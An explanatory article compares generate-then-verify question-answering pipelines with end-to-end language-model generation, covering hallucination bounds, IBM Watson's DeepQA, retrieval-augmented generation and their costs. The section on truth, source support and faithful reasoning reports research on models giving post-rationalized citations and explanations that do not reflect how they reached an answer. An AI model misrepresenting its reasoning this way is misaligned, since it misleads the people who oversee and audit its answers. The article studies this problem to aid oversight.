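# Generate-then-verify pipelines compared with end-to-end generation: factual reliability, oversight and cost

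## Answering in one pass and answering in stages

A large language model can answer a question in one pass, or it can be part of a system that answers in stages. In end-to-end generation, sometimes called "monolithic", one model turns the question into the answer, and no separate component checks the answer before the user gets it. In a generate-then-verify pipeline, one component proposes answers or claims and another accepts, rejects, scores or corrects them. A candidate is a proposed answer that the system has not yet accepted, and the verifier is the component that judges it. The verifier may be a scoring program, a second trained model, a language model instructed to check answers, a suite of software tests or a program that checks mathematical proofs.

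In a staged pipeline, an error reaches the user only if the verifier misses it, and people can read what one stage passes to the next. Whether stages are worth using in practice depends on whether they make errors easier to find and fix, and on their drawbacks. They take computing time and engineering effort, and they lose some accuracy because a verifier that rejects wrong answers will also reject some right ones.

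### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and 1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 of them, by the rule of thumb that Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev give in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

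p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

None of the probabilities in that product measures whether a statement is true. Developers first fit them to a very large body of text in which statements aren't labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes this point with an analogy. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but it can't learn to read a pet's birthday from one, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so large models rarely misspell. When a date appears only once in the training text, or never, the model still produces something with the form of a date. Confident falsehoods of this kind are usually called hallucinations.

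Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derived a lower bound on such errors. They turn the model into a classifier, which labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and they test the classifier on an even mix of valid texts and random errors. If V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, then

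generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with those of the training text. For birthdays both corrections are small, since 364 wrong dates stand against each right one. In a simplified setting the result becomes quite concrete: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear again and again, and models seldom miss them. The bound holds even for training text without a single error in it.

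It covers only the initial training, though. Later training reduces hallucinations, and a model can always abstain when it has no sufficiently reliable answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy alone on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 24% right against 22%. But OpenAI's figures also show that o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

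### Where evidence or a check can enter

As of June 2026, astronomers had confirmed orbits for 293 moons of Saturn, but the count keeps changing. Science News' *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most* gives 82. EarthSky's *128 new Saturn moons just announced. Incredible!* (2025) reports a jump from 146 to 274 on March 11, 2025, and *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* gives 285. A web search today for the number of Saturn's moons can turn up any of these figures.

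A model working end to end produces a number from its parameters, the numerical weights learned in training. It may well write "Saturn has 274 moons" if that was the count when its training text ended. The overseer sees only that sentence and any reasoning the model wrote before it. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the model reproduced an old count or guessed.

The earliest place to add evidence is before the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents and places them in the model's input along with the question. Sharpton and colleagues note that the assistants most researchers use commonly have search and similar tools switched on by default. For the Saturn question, the search might return articles giving all four counts, and the model would write its answer with those articles in its input.

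Retrieval is a real improvement on answering from parameters alone, but it isn't yet verification, because no component afterwards compares the answer with the documents or can send it back. The documents are added to the input, and the model continues from them token by token, just as it does from the question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that plan their own searches, lists several ways for false statements to survive: the passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, they may contradict each other, or the model may overlook material in the middle of a long input. The survey cites legal research tools that used retrieval and still had hallucination rates of up to 33%. In the Saturn example, the counts of moons contradict each other, and retrieval by itself has no rule for preferring the newest. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity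 Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current.

A system can also generate several candidates before checking them. The generator might propose 146, 274, 285 and 293. A verifier then scores each one, perhaps by comparing it with retrieved articles and giving more weight to recent ones. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate, or abstains if even that score is low. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, worked this way. A verifier cannot select 293 if the generator did not propose it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes discriminative verifiers, which output a number for ranking, from generative ones, which write out a judgment. Scores of 0.81 for 293 and 0.64 for 285 show an overseer which candidate won but very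 little about why. A written judgment gives a reason, though the reason may be mistaken.

Finally, the system can check a complete draft. Suppose the model writes, "Saturn has 285 moons, more than any other planet." The system splits this into atomic claims, which are short statements it can check separately. Here they are the count and the comparison with other planets. The system looks for evidence on each, finds the June 2026 count, marks the number as wrong and the comparison as right, and corrects the number.

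Some systems work in stages but don't check the draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares models that write the answer and citations in one pass with systems that add or verify citations once a draft exists. Finding a citation for a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true. A program that searches for a page to match "Saturn has 82 moons" will find one, even though that count is out of date.

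| Design | Where evidence or a check enters | What an overseer can read afterwards, if the developer stores it |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end generation | Nowhere | The answer, and any reasoning the model wrote |
| Documents supplied first | Before the answer | The search queries, the documents, the answer and its citations, but no verdict on the answer |
| Several candidates scored | Between generation and selection | Every candidate, with its score or written judgment |
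| Draft checked claim by claim | After the draft | The draft, the list of claims, the evidence and verdict for each, and the edits |

Developers can combine these, and often do. A system may retrieve documents, draft from them and then check the draft against a fresh search.

### Truth, source support, faithful reasoning and auditability

Readers who have more material to inspect still need to know what it can show. An answer is true if it matches the world. It has source support if the cited document backs the claim attached to it. The reasoning is faithful if the explanation given with the answer, including its citations, reflects how the answer was actually produced. The answer is auditable if an outsider can use the record to establish whether the system erred, and where. People often confuse these four properties, but any one can fail while the others hold.

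An answer can be false even when the cited source supports it. For example, the system answers 82 and cites the Science News article, which does give that number. The model took the number from the article and the record shows the passage, so an outsider can trace the mistake to an old article in about a minute. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats a warning from the developers of GopherCite, a 2022 model that answered with word-for-word quotations, that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

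*Source support fails.* The system answers 293 and accurately explains that the figure comes from a current list of moons, but the link beside the number leads to the EarthSky article, which lists 274. An outsider can spot the misplaced link because the record contains both documents.

*Faithful reasoning fails.* The system answers 293 and links to the current list, which confirms it. But the model produced the number from its parameters and attached the list because a matching number appeared there. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The reader can easily check the number but can't tell from the output whether the model used the list. The difference matters for the next question, where the model's parameters may hold a wrong number and a superficially similar document may be available to cite.

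Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically for retrieval. They took short statements, mostly two to four tokens long, from the model's cited answers, inserted each into a different document and asked the question again. A model that cites a document merely because it contains the right words should cite the altered document. Command R+ did so in 12% of cases when the documents were random, and in 57% when they were documents it had rated relevant but never cited. The abstract's phrase "up to 57% of the citations" is easy to misread as a rate for ordinary use. The figure is the share of altered documents that one model cited in a test designed to induce such citations, and the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be considerably lower. The same doubt about faithfulness applies to written reasoning. Anthropic, the developer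 of the Claude models, asks whether a model's step-by-step explanation shows the steps it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

An answer can be supported by its source when it is given and still be impossible to audit later. Suppose a system answers 293 after reading a linked list that gives that number. The list is a live web page, and the system saved neither a copy nor the date it read the page. If the page shows a different number six months later, an outsider can't tell whether the model misread the page or the page changed.

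Research agents, systems that search and write reports over many steps, keep logs of their queries, retrieved papers and executed code. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such logs often leave out which source supports which claim. These logs are inspectable, because a person can read the intermediate outputs, but to be auditable they would also have to let that person locate the error.

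A verifier usually tests only some of these properties. One that compares each claim with its cited page tests source support, so it would pass both the answer of 82 and the post-rationalized 293.

### Systems between the two designs

Few real systems sit at either extreme. A single model may draft, criticize and revise inside one long output. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes self-verification pipelines, where developers train a model to evaluate its own outputs or those of a fixed generator. Other systems separate the check further by using a different company's model or a program without a language model.

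Pipelines differ mostly in how independent the check is. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the agent that wrote the draft, so they confirm that the draft is consistent with itself and miss errors introduced earlier. For example, a reviewer that has only the EarthSky article will approve a count of 274 moons for Saturn. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) lists failures shared by generator and verifier among the known weaknesses of learned verifiers, and contrasts these verifiers with external checks such as unit tests and theorem provers. External checks are stronger where they exist, but no theorem prover can check how many moons Saturn has.

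Kalai and colleagues tested a method near the middle of the scale between one-pass and staged answering. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. This takes three model calls per question instead of one. Over 4,326 questions, the method lowered the share that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that the share it answered wrongly fell from 28% to 9%. Both shares also fell for the other three models tested, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

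A check by the same model can help if the model judges answers better than it produces them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap, or if its errors vary from one attempt to the next. Neither helps much with an error the model repeats. For example, a model whose training text ended in mid-2025 could easily answer 274 both times, and the system would then return that answer.

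## How IBM's Watson generated and scored candidate answers

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz for three contestants. The host reads a clue, and the first contestant to buzz in gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. Contestants therefore do better to stay silent when they're probably wrong, whereas the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize score silence no higher than a wrong answer.

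*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the design, which IBM called DeepQA. The team aimed to answer about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right and respond within about three seconds. During play, Watson searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, without access to the web. IBM had enlarged this collection beforehand with passages from related web pages. Watson drew its candidate answers from the search results and checked them with a large set of more specialized programs. It contained no large language model of today's kind.

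### From a clue to a list of candidates

Watson began by analyzing the clue. *Finding needles in the haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick", whose answer is *The Sting*. Watson's language programs identified "flick" as the lexical answer type, the word in a clue that indicates what kind of thing the answer is. They also identified two relations, that Redford acted in the flick and that Newman did. Watson could split harder clues into parts. For a clue about which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations lies farthest north, it could first find the four countries and then determine which is northernmost.

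Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the sample. About 12% of clues had no type word, only something like "it" or "this". Preparing a list of possible answers for every type was therefore impractical. Databases were not much help either, because Watson could look up the answer in one for fewer than 2% of clues.

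The next stage was primary search. For the film clue, Watson's query gave the two actors' names extra weight. Its search engines retrieved the 50 best-matching long documents, five short ones such as dictionary entries, and 20 passages of a sentence or two. Other programs queried databases.

Candidate generation then turned the search results into possible answers. When a whole encyclopedia article matched the clue, its title became a candidate. For example, the article on Merle Haggard fits one clue about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and whom Ronald Reagan pardoned in 1972. Watson also extracted names and other likely phrases from passages. It usually produced several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong.

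That was deliberate, because later stages could remove a wrong candidate but didn't search again for a missing right answer. Ferrucci and colleagues report that the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. This share is the system's coverage, and even a perfect verifier choosing from those lists could not have exceeded it. Chu-Carroll and colleagues later measured coverage of 87.17% on 3,344 questions that IBM hadn't used in development, excluding special types such as rhyming puzzles.

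A longer list of candidates would have raised coverage, but every extra candidate takes time to check, and Chu-Carroll and colleagues warn that too many wrong ones can make it harder to rank the right one first. They chose the number of search results by experiment, measuring both coverage and the accuracy of the whole system.

Watson also saved time with a soft filter. Fast scoring programs first estimated, for example, how likely each candidate was to be the right type of answer. Roughly 100 candidates passed and went on to slower checks. The rest went straight to the final ranking with only the scores they already had.

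### Checking each candidate against evidence

For each candidate that passed the filter, Watson searched again, requiring the results to contain the candidate along with words from the clue. This search looked for evidence about one answer, unlike the search in retrieval-augmented generation.

More than 50 programs, called scorers, then scored the candidates and the evidence. Some checked dates, and others checked locations, the reliability of the source or how often a candidate appeared with the clue's terms. For example, one clue concerned a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that checked dates could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

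Ferrucci and colleagues show why Watson needed more than one scorer with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which the search returns the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". The first scorer counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving rare words more weight. It can't distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both names occur in the same passage with the same surrounding words. The second looks for the longest similar sequences of words, such as the date, and also gives the two men nearly identical scores. The third compares logical forms, which are diagrams of who did what to whom. Only this scorer clearly separates the two, giving Nixon the higher score because he receives the pardon in the passage, as the missing person does in the clue, while Ford grants it.

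Watson used cruder scorers alongside those that compared logical forms. A logical-form scorer needs a passage that states the fact directly and a correct grammatical analysis of that passage. Cruder scorers can still help when the evidence is scattered over many passages. Ferrucci and colleagues found that no single algorithm dominated.

### Merging, ranking and the evidence profile

Before ranking, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012) explain in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that this combined evidence found under different names. If a clue asks for a president from Massachusetts, one text may establish that "John F. Kennedy" was a president and another that "Jack Kennedy" came from Massachusetts. Neither name has evidence for both facts until Watson merges them. Merging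 could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, if Watson mistakenly merged "J.F.K." with the airport of that name and then displayed the airport's name. To reduce that risk, Watson normally kept whichever name had ranked higher before the merger.

The system then had to turn each candidate's scores into one number. IBM used logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ))

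Each x is a score, or feature, and each β is its weight. A weighted sum of 0 produces a confidence of 50%, and a sum of 1.7 produces about 85%. Engineers ran Watson on about 25,000 old clues with known answers, which yielded 5.7 million question-candidate pairs with 550 features each. A learning program then found the weights that best separated right candidates from wrong ones. Watson applied such models in seven successive phases. One phase kept the top 100 candidates, and a later one compared only the top five.

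The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* estimates that one question could involve 100 candidate answers, 100 pieces of evidence for each and up to 100 scorers, or about a million values. Nobody can follow a decision through that many numbers, so IBM's engineers grouped related scores into an evidence profile, a bar chart with a few dimensions.

Ferrucci and colleagues show Watson's profile for the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". A simple search engine favors Bolivia, because the news often reported its border dispute with Chile. The profile compares Bolivia with Argentina on location, passage support, popularity, source reliability and type. Bolivia scores well on popularity, but Argentina has strong support from location, passages and reliable sources, and Watson correctly ranked it first.

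This chart can help an engineer diagnose a wrong answer. If Watson had answered Bolivia, a tall popularity bar next to a short location bar would suggest checking the geographic scorer or the weight given to popularity. Unlike a language model's explanation of its own answer, which can be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached it, the chart is computed from scores that went into the ranking.

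The chart is still a summary, since each bar combines many scores that may disagree. A weight also depends on the other features. If two scorers measure nearly the same thing, the learning program may divide the credit between them in a way that is a poor guide to how good either one is. Ferrucci and colleagues observed that an algorithm's impact changed as they added others that overlapped with it. Some of the useful information concerns the scorers rather than the world. Gondek and colleagues added features recording that a scorer had produced no value, and their method for handling such gaps raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. They also rescaled each score against those of the other candidates for the same clue. Argentina's confidence could therefore change because a different country was removed from the list, which a chart comparing Argentina with Bolivia wouldn't show.

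### When to buzz

Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top candidate exceeded a threshold. The share answered is the percentage of clues the system attempts, and precision is the percentage of those it gets right. Raising the threshold lowers the share answered and, if the confidence estimates are reasonably accurate, raises precision.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% right if they had to answer every question. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so all its right answers rank above all its wrong ones. If it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, that half includes every right answer, and its precision is 80%. The second system's estimates are useless, so its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers. The systems differ only in how well their confidence estimates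 separate right answers from wrong ones.

By 2010, Watson could answer 70% of clues with about 85% precision on test sets of more than 2,000 questions. It therefore answered about 60% of all clues correctly and about 10% incorrectly, and left 30% unanswered. The unanswered clues presumably include some whose answers the search had missed. A good confidence threshold can't recover a missing candidate, but it can keep the system from giving a wrong answer.

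The threshold itself was a matter of strategy. If a clue is worth D dollars and the confidence c is accurate, the expected change in score from answering is

c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D

which is positive when c is above 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that Watson used a threshold near 50% in most situations. Their simulations suggested going somewhat lower on the first buzz, since a silent contestant leaves the points to opponents. On the other hand, Watson was slightly overconfident around 50%, and its wrong answers there often gave the right one away, so they thought 50% may have been prudent. Near the end of a game the best threshold could change completely. With 4,000 points against an opponent's 10,000 and one $1,200 clue left before the final round, Watson had to buzz however unsure it was, because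 otherwise it could no longer catch up.

The same arithmetic applies outside a quiz. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 90% for k = 9. The threshold can change with the stakes while the scorers stay the same, but this works only if answers given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten.

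### Older pipelines and exchangeable parts

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which a team of four had developed over six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems at TREC, a US evaluation in which programs answered fairly simple questions from a collection of about a million documents. IBM spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. Ferrucci and colleagues give these figures:

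| System or player | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

The human figures aren't quite comparable, because people could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer, and the programs didn't have to do this in their tests.

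Watson's large improvement over PIQUANT doesn't show that pipelines beat end-to-end systems, because PIQUANT was a pipeline too. It analyzed the question, determined the answer type, searched and then selected an answer. IBM first spent many months adding published algorithms to that standard sequence, with little effect. DeepQA instead pursued many interpretations and candidates at once and let no component settle the answer alone. The improvement can't be credited to this design alone, because PIQUANT got four weeks of adaptation and Watson got about three years of work, during which the team also changed its tests, engineering methods and office arrangements.

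A second experiment is better evidence for the claim that building a system in stages lets developers exchange its parts. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University took question-analysis and candidate-generation components from two older systems, PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, and added them to DeepQA to answer TREC questions, which took a few weeks. Accuracy rose from about 35% to more than 60%. Each older system scored below 50% when run whole, even though its developers had built it for this task. When IBM repeated the test in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%.

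Watson's components were exchangeable because a new one only had to submit candidates or scores in a common format, and it could keep its own way of classifying answers. Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that progress would have been slower if every algorithm's developer had needed to agree with every other. However, the learned weights used in the final ranking depended on all the components together. For TREC, the team retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, and some of the gain surely came from that and not from the borrowed components. Gondek and colleagues say that the models needed retraining to measure the effect of any change to a component, so an engineer could replace a part quickly but had to run the whole system again to judge it.

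### What it cost

A core team of about 20 researchers and engineers worked on Watson for three years before Ferrucci and colleagues published their account. By then the team had run more than 5,500 experiments, each using about 2,000 processor hours, for a total of about 11 million hours. By late 2010 it had run more than 8,000 experiments, according to Ferrucci's slides, also titled *Building Watson* (2010).

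Answering also took a lot of computing. An early version needed two hours per question on one processor. IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds. The total amount of computing stayed about the same, since 2,500 cores running for three seconds add up to about two hours. The candidates were independent enough for Watson to check them in parallel, which made the pipeline fast enough for a live game.

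### "What is Toronto?????"

In February 2011, Watson played a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful Jeopardy! champions. Its best-known error came in Final Jeopardy, the last clue of a game, for which contestants see a category, place a bet and then all have to answer. In the first game, the category was "U.S. Cities" and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second-largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????", but the correct answer was Chicago.

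The five question marks signaled low confidence, as IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains. Answering viewers' questions for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), Ferrucci put the confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* puts it at about 30%. Either figure is well below the usual threshold, so Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

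Watson's search had found the correct answer, Chicago, but its scoring ranked Toronto higher. The clue referred to the city only as "its", so only the category title, "U.S. Cities", indicated that the answer had to be American. Watson had learned from old games not to rely on titles, because answers did not always match them. The answers to other clues under "U.S. Cities" had included the Erie Canal and shuffleboard. Ferrucci said that Watson had also found more World War II evidence for Toronto, through the city's Lester Pearson airport.

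Ferrucci's best evidence for this explanation is that Watson put Chicago first, with higher confidence, when the clue's text included the words "This U.S. City". He also told a viewer that two copies of Watson with identical code and data would give identical responses, so if only the wording changes, the wording accounts for the new answer. Other parts of IBM's explanation are less certain. According to eWeek, Ferrucci thought Watson was "probably" confused because there are American towns called Toronto and because the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Both reasons are plausible, but changing a title or type word doesn't test either of them.

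Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681. Contestants bet before they see the clue, so the small bet was not a further sign of low confidence in Toronto. Tesauro and colleagues explain that Watson estimated its chances from the category title, and they list US cities among the categories where its confidence was unusually low. Watson was also far ahead with another game to play. It won the match with 77,147 points, against 24,000 for Jennings and 21,600 for Rutter.

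Other errors in the match arose elsewhere in the pipeline. When a clue called for a period in art, Watson looked for an artist instead. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* notes that the right answer was on its list with a low probability, so scoring had failed again. Another clue called for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* reports that Watson answered "leg", which was the right body part but not the oddity. The New Atlantis points out that the system also failed to merge "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn", treating them as different answers. A viewer who saw only the final responses could have spotted all these mistakes, but would have had to guess whether each came from bad search or bad scoring.

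### Watson in medicine

IBM soon turned to health care. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) set out a plan for a system that would support doctors' decisions with evidence. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that oncologists at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson on lung cancer treatment.

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of a medical version of Watson on 500 multiple-choice questions from exam preparation material, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. Watson got 42.0% right, compared with 30.6% for a simple program that counted how often each option appeared in retrieved passages and about 20% for guessing. Because the right answer was always among the options, Watson's errors came from misjudging the candidates, not from failing to generate the right one.

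Lally and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the form of the questions. A *Jeopardy!* clue is short, nearly every word in it matters, and a single document often contains the answer. A patient's history contains irrelevant details, which diluted the right option's score, and reaching the answer may take several steps. Their system, WatsonPaths, broke the history into separate findings and asked Watson about each one, for example what a particular disease causes. It connected the answers in a graph leading from symptoms to possible diagnoses and calculated how strongly the whole graph supported each option. This raised overall accuracy to 48.0%, and accuracy on the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis rose from 53.8% to 64.1%.

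The graph was also meant to help people check the result. Lally and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that systems relying heavily on machine learning can't explain their answers clearly, and they modeled their graphs on ones drawn by medical experts. A doctor could see from such a graph that the system inferred Parkinson's disease from a resting tremor before naming the affected part of the brain, and could dispute that inference. The evaluation measured accuracy on exam questions but didn't test whether the graphs helped doctors catch more of the system's mistakes.

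## Giving the generator evidence before it answers

Watson needed more than 50 scoring programs partly because none of them could reliably read a passage and pick out the answer. In the mid-2010s researchers began training neural networks to do this, and within a few years question-answering systems no longer needed most of Watson's hand-built stages. They still needed search, which current chatbots also use.

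### Copying an answer from a passage

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, describe DrQA, a system with two stages, a retriever and a reader. The retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and returns the five best matches. The reader, a neural network, scores each word in those articles as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. DrQA returns the short stretch of text whose start and end scores have the highest product.

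DrQA copies its answer from an article, so a person can trace it to the exact sentence. It may copy the wrong words, but it can't produce a name or number that isn't in the article.

Chen and colleagues tested DrQA on questions that people had written while looking at a particular Wikipedia paragraph. Its reading component answered 69.5% correctly when given that paragraph and 49.4% when given the whole article. When DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia, it answered 27.1% correctly. The five articles it retrieved contained the answer's text for 77.8% of the questions, so most of the errors happened after a search that had apparently succeeded. Some of the questions were ambiguous without the original paragraph.

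DrQA was far simpler than Watson, but it was less accurate than YodaQA, an open-source system modeled on Watson, on a set of older TREC questions. YodaQA answered 31.3% correctly, against 25.4% for the version of DrQA that Chen and colleagues preferred. YodaQA could also use databases, while DrQA had only Wikipedia.

### Answering from the parameters alone

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how well a language model could answer questions without search. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling gaps in text, and trained it further on questions and answers. In the "closed-book" test, it received only the question. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 25.9% with 220 million parameters to 32.6% with 11 billion. The best system that used search scored 41.5%.

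These scores somewhat understate T5's accuracy, because the scoring program required an exact match with a reference answer. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the program had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Many of the others used different wording or gave a valid answer missing from the reference list.

A person reading T5's answer cannot trace it to a source. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the model stores knowledge "in an inexplicable way" and "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". They also had no direct way to correct or delete a single fact in the model, whereas with DrQA someone could edit the Wikipedia article.

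### Retrieval-augmented generation and its formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a search stage with a model that writes its answers freely. They divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. A second network turns the question into a vector too. The better a passage's vector matches the question's, the higher the probability the retriever gives that passage. The generator, a model called BART, then works out how likely each answer is with each passage in turn. The system adds up the results:

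p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages z, usually five or ten of them in training. The retriever computes p(z|x), the weight of each passage, and the generator computes p(y|x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and that passage.

Suppose the question is again how many moons Saturn has, and the retriever finds two documents, the EarthSky article with its count of 274 and the current list with 293. The retriever gives the article a weight of 0.7 and the list 0.3. With the article as input, the generator gives "274" a probability of 0.8 and "293" a probability of 0.05. With the list, it gives them 0.1 and 0.85. Then

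p(274|x) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

p(293|x) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29

and the system answers 274. The generator read both documents well. The mistake lies in the weights, which reflect how well a passage matches the question and not how recent it is. With the weights reversed, 293 would win by 0.61 to 0.31.

The formula partly shows where an answer came from. Of the 0.59 for "274", 0.56 came through the EarthSky article, so an engineer would know to look there. The other 0.03 came through a list that doesn't contain the number, so the generator must have supplied it from its parameters. Lewis and colleagues saw their system do this in practice. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, it still answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions correctly, whereas a system that copies its answers from passages would have scored zero. These answers improve accuracy,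 but nobody can trace them to a passage.

A second version of the system can reweigh the passages for every token. When Lewis and colleagues had it write a *Jeopardy!* clue about Ernest Hemingway, the weight shifted to one passage as the model began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and to another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, apparently because the model could finish the title from memory.

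On Natural Questions, retrieval-augmented generation scored 44.5%, compared with 36.6% for the best T5, although its generator, BART, had only 400 million parameters to T5's 11 billion. The retrieval system was also easier to update. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and gave the system a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the matching copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 ones. With the wrong copy, these figures fell to 12% and 4%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so changing the documents was enough to update most of the answers.

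### An early contest between search and memory

The EfficientQA competition, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020, compared the two approaches under limits on file size. Documents, parameters and code all counted toward the limit, so teams had to choose between storing text and storing a larger model. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report that 18 teams submitted 39 systems and that every top entry used retrieval.

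When systems were limited to about 6 gigabytes, the best entry got 53.3% of the questions right, compared with 28% for a closed-book T5 of similar size. That entry came within a percentage point of the best system with no size limit. When the limit was about 500 megabytes, the best entry got 33.4%, compared with 17.6% for a small T5. The retrieval teams saved space by discarding Wikipedia pages that were unlikely to be useful and compressing the rest.

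The margin overstates the advantage of retrieval, because the organizers supplied the T5 systems as reference points, while the contestants spent months improving theirs. DPR, a retrieval system that the organizers also supplied, beat T5 by less, scoring 36.6% even without a size limit.

Retrieval didn't always give people evidence to check, either. The system that won the 500-megabyte track by automatic scoring stored 2.3 million machine-written questions with their answers. It found the stored question most like the new one and returned that question's answer. A person could trace the answer to the stored question but not to a passage of evidence.

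### Models that run their own searches

The systems of 2020 searched once, using the user's question, and gave the generator a fixed number of passages. A current model can use search as a tool. It writes a query, and a program runs the query and adds the results to the model's input. The model's next output can be another query, a request to open one of the pages, or an answer, which ends the search.

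Letting the model search before it answers helps with questions that need several steps. One test question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of the television series *The Sopranos*. The model has to find out who created the series before it can search for that person's films and compare their dates. The question comes from FACTS, a group of tests that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues ran on 15 models in December 2025 (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). The models all used the same search engine, and their averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate, averaged only 3.4.

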